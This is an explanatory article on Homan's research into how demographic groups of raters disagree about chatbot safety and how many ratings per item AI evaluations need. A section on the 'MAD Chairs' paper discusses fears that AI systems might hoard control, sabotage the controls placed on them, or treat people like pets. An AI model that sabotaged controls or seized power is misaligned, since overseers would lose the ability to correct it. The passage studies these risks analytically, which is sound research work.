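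In DICES-350, neither age nor gender had a significant index on its own. White men had the highest index, at 1.26, followed by Latine women at 1.20. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. At the low end, Asian women had an index of 0.54, meaning they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. One possible reason is that GRASP put East Asian and South Asian women in the same category. The multilevel study estimated that East Asian women gave fewer "unsafe" verdicts than East Asian men, while South Asian women gave more than South Asian men.

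These groups were small too, with nine White men and nine Asian women. Testing many groups also produces some significant results by chance. After a correction for this, the index for White men remained significant, but those for Latine women and Asian women did not.

Which rater traits matter depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to D3, a set of social media posts that more than 4,000 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Age and region both had significant effects in D3, and members of several regional groups agreed more with each other than with outsiders. A developer who stopped recruiting raters by age because of the DICES results could miss differences between age groups in another test.

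Knowing which groups rate safety differently can help a developer decide which raters to recruit. In *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (2024), Parrish, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues used existing safety ratings to test a recruitment policy designed to miss as few problems as possible. The policy caught more of the problems that minority groups had flagged, without lowering overall precision (the share of flagged conversations that really were problems).

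### Later work and other explanations

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) have since found smaller demographic effects in the same data. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, they reanalysed the DICES answers about unfair bias. They looked for polarised conversations, where ratings form two separate peaks, and tested whether demographic groups accounted for the split better than random groups of the same size. Most conversations were not polarised. Ethnicity was the strongest factor, but on a scale from −1 to 1 no significant effect was larger than 0.07 in DICES-350 or 0.14 in DICES-990. The paper's formula and its explanation give opposite meanings to the sign of an effect, so only the sizes are clear. The paper also reports 123 ratings for every DICES-350 conversation, which indicates that the analysis included the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

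The small effects are consistent with the lynching-tree example. A group may differ sharply from other raters on the few conversations that concern it and agree with them on the rest, so its average difference over the whole dataset would be small.

Even a clear difference between groups has several possible causes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous wording in the safety policy and real differences in values. Mistakes call for better training, ambiguous wording calls for clearer instructions, and differences in values call for a decision about whose view should count. The demographic studies cannot separate these causes. If one group reads "controversial topic" more broadly than another, its members will give more "unsafe" verdicts even if everyone has the same values.

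Researchers have also used or extended the approach elsewhere. *SimBench* (2025) includes DICES-990 in its tests of whether language models can simulate the answers of human groups, a task close to Homan's work on label distributions. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 responses to 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images from raters in 30 demographic groups. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect. In DICES-350, agreement within the groups GRASP reports ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so judgements of images seem to vary about as much as judgements of conversations.

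### MAD Chairs

Homan has also co-written a paper on the wider risks of AI. In *MAD Chairs*, Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) respond to predictions by Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton that intelligent machines will treat people like pets or hoard control. They argue that such behaviour would be a failure of intelligence, and that the danger may come from "intelligence not quite far enough beyond our own". They do not estimate how likely it is.

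They also criticise the usual way of testing AI safety, which is to measure how well a system follows human norms. The norms may be wrong, the AI may sabotage the controls, and people may not trust even a correct system. They propose instead requiring an AI to master a harmless game before anyone trusts it with a serious situation of the same structure.

In the game, there are more players than chairs, and a player wins a round only by choosing a chair that nobody else chooses. MAD stands for "mutually assured destruction". With five players and four chairs, at most three can win a round, because at least two must collide. Santos-Lang and Homan compare three strategies for repeated play:

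- Under *caste*, the same three players win every round and the other two always lose.
- Under *turn-taking*, the players who owe the most favours from earlier rounds take the losing chair, so everyone wins 60% of the time.
- Under *gaslighting*, a coalition shuts someone out. If four players secretly coordinate against the fifth, each of the four wins 75% of the time.

Gaslighting beats basic turn-taking for the four conspirators, but the result reverses if players may sit out a round. One player can then step aside while the other four all win, so with turn-taking each player wins 80% of rounds. With n players and m chairs, turn-taking wins by (n − m)²/(mn), which is positive whenever there are more players than chairs. This advantage requires players to be willing to step aside when their turn comes.

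Santos-Lang and Homan's main theorem concerns only caste and turn-taking. It states that players who switch whenever switching improves their long-run results will all end up taking turns. The proof begins with the lowest-ranked caste player, who always loses and would gain if everybody took turns. It then assumes that the remaining caste players would follow. But in the five-player game, three of those players win every round, and turn-taking would cut their success rate from 100% to 60%. The proof gives no reason why they would accept this, so it does not show that a powerful AI would share control with people out of self-interest.

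In preliminary tests, Santos-Lang and Homan asked five models to recommend moves for all the players, and judged that all five would fail. GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview did not even maximise the number of winners in each round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a caste system and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a fixed rotation, both of which Santos-Lang and Homan considered inferior to turn-taking based on past favours. DeepSeek-V3 could not justify its proposal convincingly. Much stronger models have since replaced all five, so the results are weak evidence about current AI. The models were also only advising other players, and a model that recommends turn-taking might not take turns when it is one of the players.

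## Deciding how many raters an AI test needs

DICES has safety ratings from more than 100 raters on each of 350 conversations. Few developers can afford that many, so even those who accept that raters disagree about safety have to decide how to spend a limited budget. A test with N items and K ratings per item requires N × K ratings. A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 conversations once each, or ten conversations 100 times each. Since 2023 Homan has studied this choice with several co-authors, including Chris Welty and Flip Korn of Google Research and Deepak Pandita, a doctoral student at RIT.

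If a test measures only the average rating, more items are better. The variance of that average, a measure of how much it would change from one sample to the next, is

V(items)/N + V(raters)/(N × K),

where V(items) is the variance between items and V(raters) is the variance between raters' answers to the same item. For a fixed budget, the second term is the same however the developer divides the ratings, and the first shrinks as N grows. One rating per item therefore gives the most precise average. But the average is the same for a chatbot that offends a tenth of raters in every conversation and one that offends every rater in a tenth of its conversations. A developer can tell these chatbots apart only by collecting several ratings of the same conversation.

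### Simulating a test

Leaderboards often rank AI models by margins small enough to be due to chance. Basile, Sarvazyan and González warn in *How Many Samples Do We Need?* that many tests of language software are too small to detect real differences, which leads researchers to overstate improvements. In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (2023), Wein, Homan and colleagues, including Lora Aroyo and Welty, looked for reliable ways to calculate the p-value of one model's lead over another when both the items and the ratings are samples.

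With real models, nobody knows for certain which is better, so nobody can check whether a p-value is right. Wein and colleagues therefore simulated a test in which one model is better by design:

1. For each of 1,000 items, draw an average rating between 0 and 1 and a spread, then draw five human ratings around that average.
2. For model A, draw five more ratings from the same distribution. A matches the human population perfectly, though not the particular people in the sample.
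3. For model B, move each item's average up or down by a random amount, no larger than a set limit, and draw five ratings around the new average.
4. Score both models against the human ratings and record A's lead.
5. Pool the two models' ratings, draw two new sets from the pool, and record the lead again. Any lead is now due to chance.
6. Repeat many times. The p-value is the average share of chance leads that are at least as large as A's real lead.

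The models in this simulation produce ratings themselves, as an automatic detector of toxic comments does. They are not chatbots whose replies people rate.

The result depends on the metric, the rule for scoring a model. Wein and colleagues compared eight, including *mean absolute error* (MAE):

MAE = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − gᵢ|,

where mᵢ is the average of the model's ratings of item i and gᵢ is the average of the human ratings. Lower is better, so A's lead is B's error minus A's. Another metric, *wins*, counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human average.

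When B's averages were off by at most 0.05, the p-value for MAE was 0.07 with five ratings per item and about 0.35 with one. The p-value for wins was 0.002 with five ratings and about 0.1 with one. Extra ratings clearly helped, but the five-rating test cost five times as much, so these results do not show how best to divide a fixed budget.

Google has published the simulator's code as the Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET). Its main use is power analysis, which estimates how likely a test is to detect a real difference between two versions of an AI system. Homan, Wein, Welty and Aroyo first used the simulator to compare N with K in a workshop paper, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*. They found that telling similar models apart takes more raters per item than researchers usually recruit.

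### Why extra ratings can be worth more than extra items

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) fitted the simulator to seven real datasets, mostly of offensive or hateful text. They conclude that even with 1,000 items, a test using MAE needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to reach significance (a p-value below 0.05). For a fixed budget, they usually got lower p-values from fewer items with more ratings each.

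This is consistent with the variance formula because MAE takes an absolute value for each item before averaging, so noise in an item's ratings does not cancel out. Suppose ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.2 and model B's average is off by 0.05. With five ratings per item from people and from each model, the perfect model has an expected error of 0.101 from sampling noise alone, and B's is 0.109. With 100 ratings, the errors are 0.023 and 0.051. The gap between the models is then more than three times as large and varies less from item to item, which more than makes up for having a twentieth as many items. Once the noise is small compared with B's error, further ratings add little. In Homan and colleagues' simulation of toxic comments, using fewer items with more ratings each stopped helping before K reached 500.

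The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance with MAE on four of the datasets, using the best value of K. The columns show the most that B's average for an item could be off, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Amazon reviews | 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
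| Tweets about Brexit | Not reached | 100,000 | 10,000 |

These results show that 25 raters per item is not a universal minimum. Homan and colleagues don't tie that figure to a particular dataset or size of difference between models. The budgets in the table range from 500 to 100,000 ratings, and halving that difference multiplies the budget by at least four.

Even with these budgets, a test has a considerable risk of missing the difference. They are the smallest budgets for which the *average* p-value over many simulated tests falls below 0.05. If scores follow a bell curve, tests with an average p-value of exactly 0.05 detect the difference only about three times in four. Detecting it nine times in ten would take nearly 60% more items.

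### When 1,000 ratings are enough

Safety raters usually choose between categories, such as "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", instead of giving a number. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulator to such labels. They found that for every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one metric. The smallest budget that was enough almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

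In this version, model A draws its answers from each item's label distribution. Model B draws from a mixture of that distribution and a random one. In the main results, the random part makes up 30% of the mixture.

Pandita and colleagues used four metrics: accuracy, total variation, wins and KL divergence. For *accuracy*, they counted the items on which the most common human label matched the model's most common label. For *total variation*, they added up the differences between the human and model shares for each label, then averaged over items. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance on accuracy and on total variation, with the best K in brackets.

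| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
| D3 offensive posts | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Job tweets: point of view | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Job tweets: events | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

On four of the five sets of labels, accuracy worked best with one or two ratings per item, because plurality labels hide small differences. Suppose people split 60/40 between "safe" and "unsafe", and the random part of model B splits 50/50, so that B's answers split 57/43. With enough ratings, the plurality label is "safe" for people and for both models, so accuracy cannot distinguish A from B. Total variation still can, because each of B's shares is off by three percentage points.

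The best values of K for total variation leave very few items. For DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover six conversations. For the job-event question, 250 ratings at 240 per tweet cover only one tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because model B is slightly wrong on every item. A real chatbot may handle most conversations well and fail badly on a few subjects, which a test of six conversations would probably miss. A developer should therefore decide how many subjects and kinds of harm a test must cover before using the simulator to choose K.

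### Accounting for the same raters

All these simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, most raters label many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. If the same K people rate every item, the variance of the average rating has an extra term:

V(strictness)/K,

where V(strictness) is the variance between raters' general leanings. Adding items does not reduce this term. Five people who rate 10,000 conversations are still a sample of only five people.

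In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues tested how much this matters. They resampled real people's answers instead of drawing ratings from a formula. For DICES, one version of their simulation drew a single set of raters and used it for every conversation. Another drew new raters for each conversation, which ignores individual raters' habits. They made model B worse by altering a share of its answers at random.

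The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance on DICES. The researchers tested budgets of up to 50,000 ratings and values of K up to 100.

| Metric | 30% altered, same raters | 30% altered, new raters | 20% altered, same raters | 20% altered, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | Not reached | 25,000 |
| MAE | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Wins | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
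| KL divergence | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

Ignoring raters' habits makes p-values too low. With 30% of B's answers altered and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the lowest p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with new raters for each conversation and 0.045 with the same raters throughout. Both are below 0.05, so the budget in the table is the same either way. With 20% altered, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings with new raters, but at no tested budget with the same raters.

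The toxic comments showed a similar effect. The people who labelled them had worked in groups, and everyone in a group rated the same batch of 20 comments. With 30% of B's answers altered, the budget for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when Pandita and colleagues kept those groups together.

### Why the recommended numbers differ

A developer who reads these papers could conclude that a test needs 1,000, 25,000, or more than 50,000 ratings. The answers differ partly because the papers use "MAE" for different measures. Homan and colleagues compare average ratings, while Pandita and colleagues' May paper compares the shares of raters who chose each label, which makes its MAE similar to total variation. Accuracy discards those shares and usually needs more ratings.

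The size of the difference between the models matters at least as much. A model with 30% of its answers altered at random is much worse than a perfect one. In the May study, these alterations lowered B's accuracy on DICES by about 15 percentage points, and detecting even that gap took 5,000 ratings. Two versions of a commercial model may differ by far less.

Assumptions about raters explain only some of the remaining differences. *Forest vs Tree* needed 1,000 ratings for accuracy on DICES, while the May study needed 5,000 even with new raters for each conversation. The two studies also made model B worse in different ways, and one drew answers from a fitted distribution where the other resampled real answers.

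These differences matter for a figure that Google gave developers in March 2026. Korn and Welty (2026) wrote in *Building better AI benchmarks* that around 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results if the developer chooses K to suit the metric. They compare the options to asking 1,000 people to try one restaurant meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals. They are right to advise choosing the metric first and to warn that a poor split can waste a larger budget.

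The figure of 1,000 ratings is close to a best case. It comes from *Forest vs Tree*, where model B was 30% random and every rating was independent. Even there, accuracy needed 2,500 ratings on two datasets. In the May study, which used the same raters throughout and altered 20% of B's answers, none of the eight metrics reached significance on DICES with fewer than 2,500 ratings. For a developer comparing two similar chatbots, 1,000 ratings may not be enough.

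### One label per item in training data

Some earlier research favoured the opposite strategy for training data. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014), Lin, Mausam and Weld argued that, on a fixed budget, collecting one label each for many examples often produces a more accurate classifier than collecting several labels each for fewer examples. They also identified three factors that can make relabelling worthwhile: how complex a pattern the classifier can learn, how accurate the workers are, and the size of the budget.

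One label per item can work in training because a classifier learns from many similar examples. If one rater mislabels an insult, correct labels on other insults can outweigh the mistake. A test that compares label distributions item by item needs more than one label per item, because a single label cannot show how people divide over a conversation. Lin, Mausam and Weld also treated disagreement as error, whereas Homan treats much of it as information. Their advice still suits some tests, as the accuracy results in *Forest vs Tree* show. It may also suit a developer who only wants to know what share of a chatbot's replies raters find unsafe, because the variance formula then favours more conversations.

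### Limits of the simulations

Every budget in these studies comes from comparing an artificial model with a perfect one. When two real models are compared, both are imperfect, and their mistakes may cluster in certain subjects. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the simulator to reproduce the complexity of real models' predictions. For systems that write text, they suggest having people rate each model's output and comparing the ratings directly, but did not test this.

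The large crowds are also partly artificial. DICES began with 123 raters and 350 conversations, or at most 43,050 overall verdicts, so a simulated test with 50,000 has to reuse some of them. The toxic comments had only five raters each, so drawing 100 ratings for one comment repeats those five people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for the toxic comments. The low budgets for the toxic comments may therefore partly reflect their small groups of raters.

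The group has not yet checked the recommended budgets by collecting new ratings. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues explain that this would require several datasets with more ratings than a test needs, which their lab could not afford. The proposal for Pandita's doctoral thesis, *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026), includes a plan to collect data for such a check. The thesis also covers agreement within political groups. In an earlier study of the vicarious-offense data, Pandita, Homan and others found that political independents agreed with each other, and with everyone else, more than Democrats or Republicans did.

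Homan and colleagues note that their method estimates errors due to chance, not bias in who takes part. A significant result can therefore come from raters who don't represent the people who will use a chatbot. Recruiting 1,000 more White raters for the lynching-tree conversation would give a more precise estimate of White raters' opinion but no information about Black raters' views.

Measuring several groups separately would take far more ratings than measuring the crowd as a whole. With 25 raters from each of the 12 combinations of age and ethnicity in DICES, every conversation would need 300 ratings, so 1,000 ratings would cover only three conversations. Pandita and colleagues plan to study how the best balance of N and K changes when a test has to be fair to particular groups.
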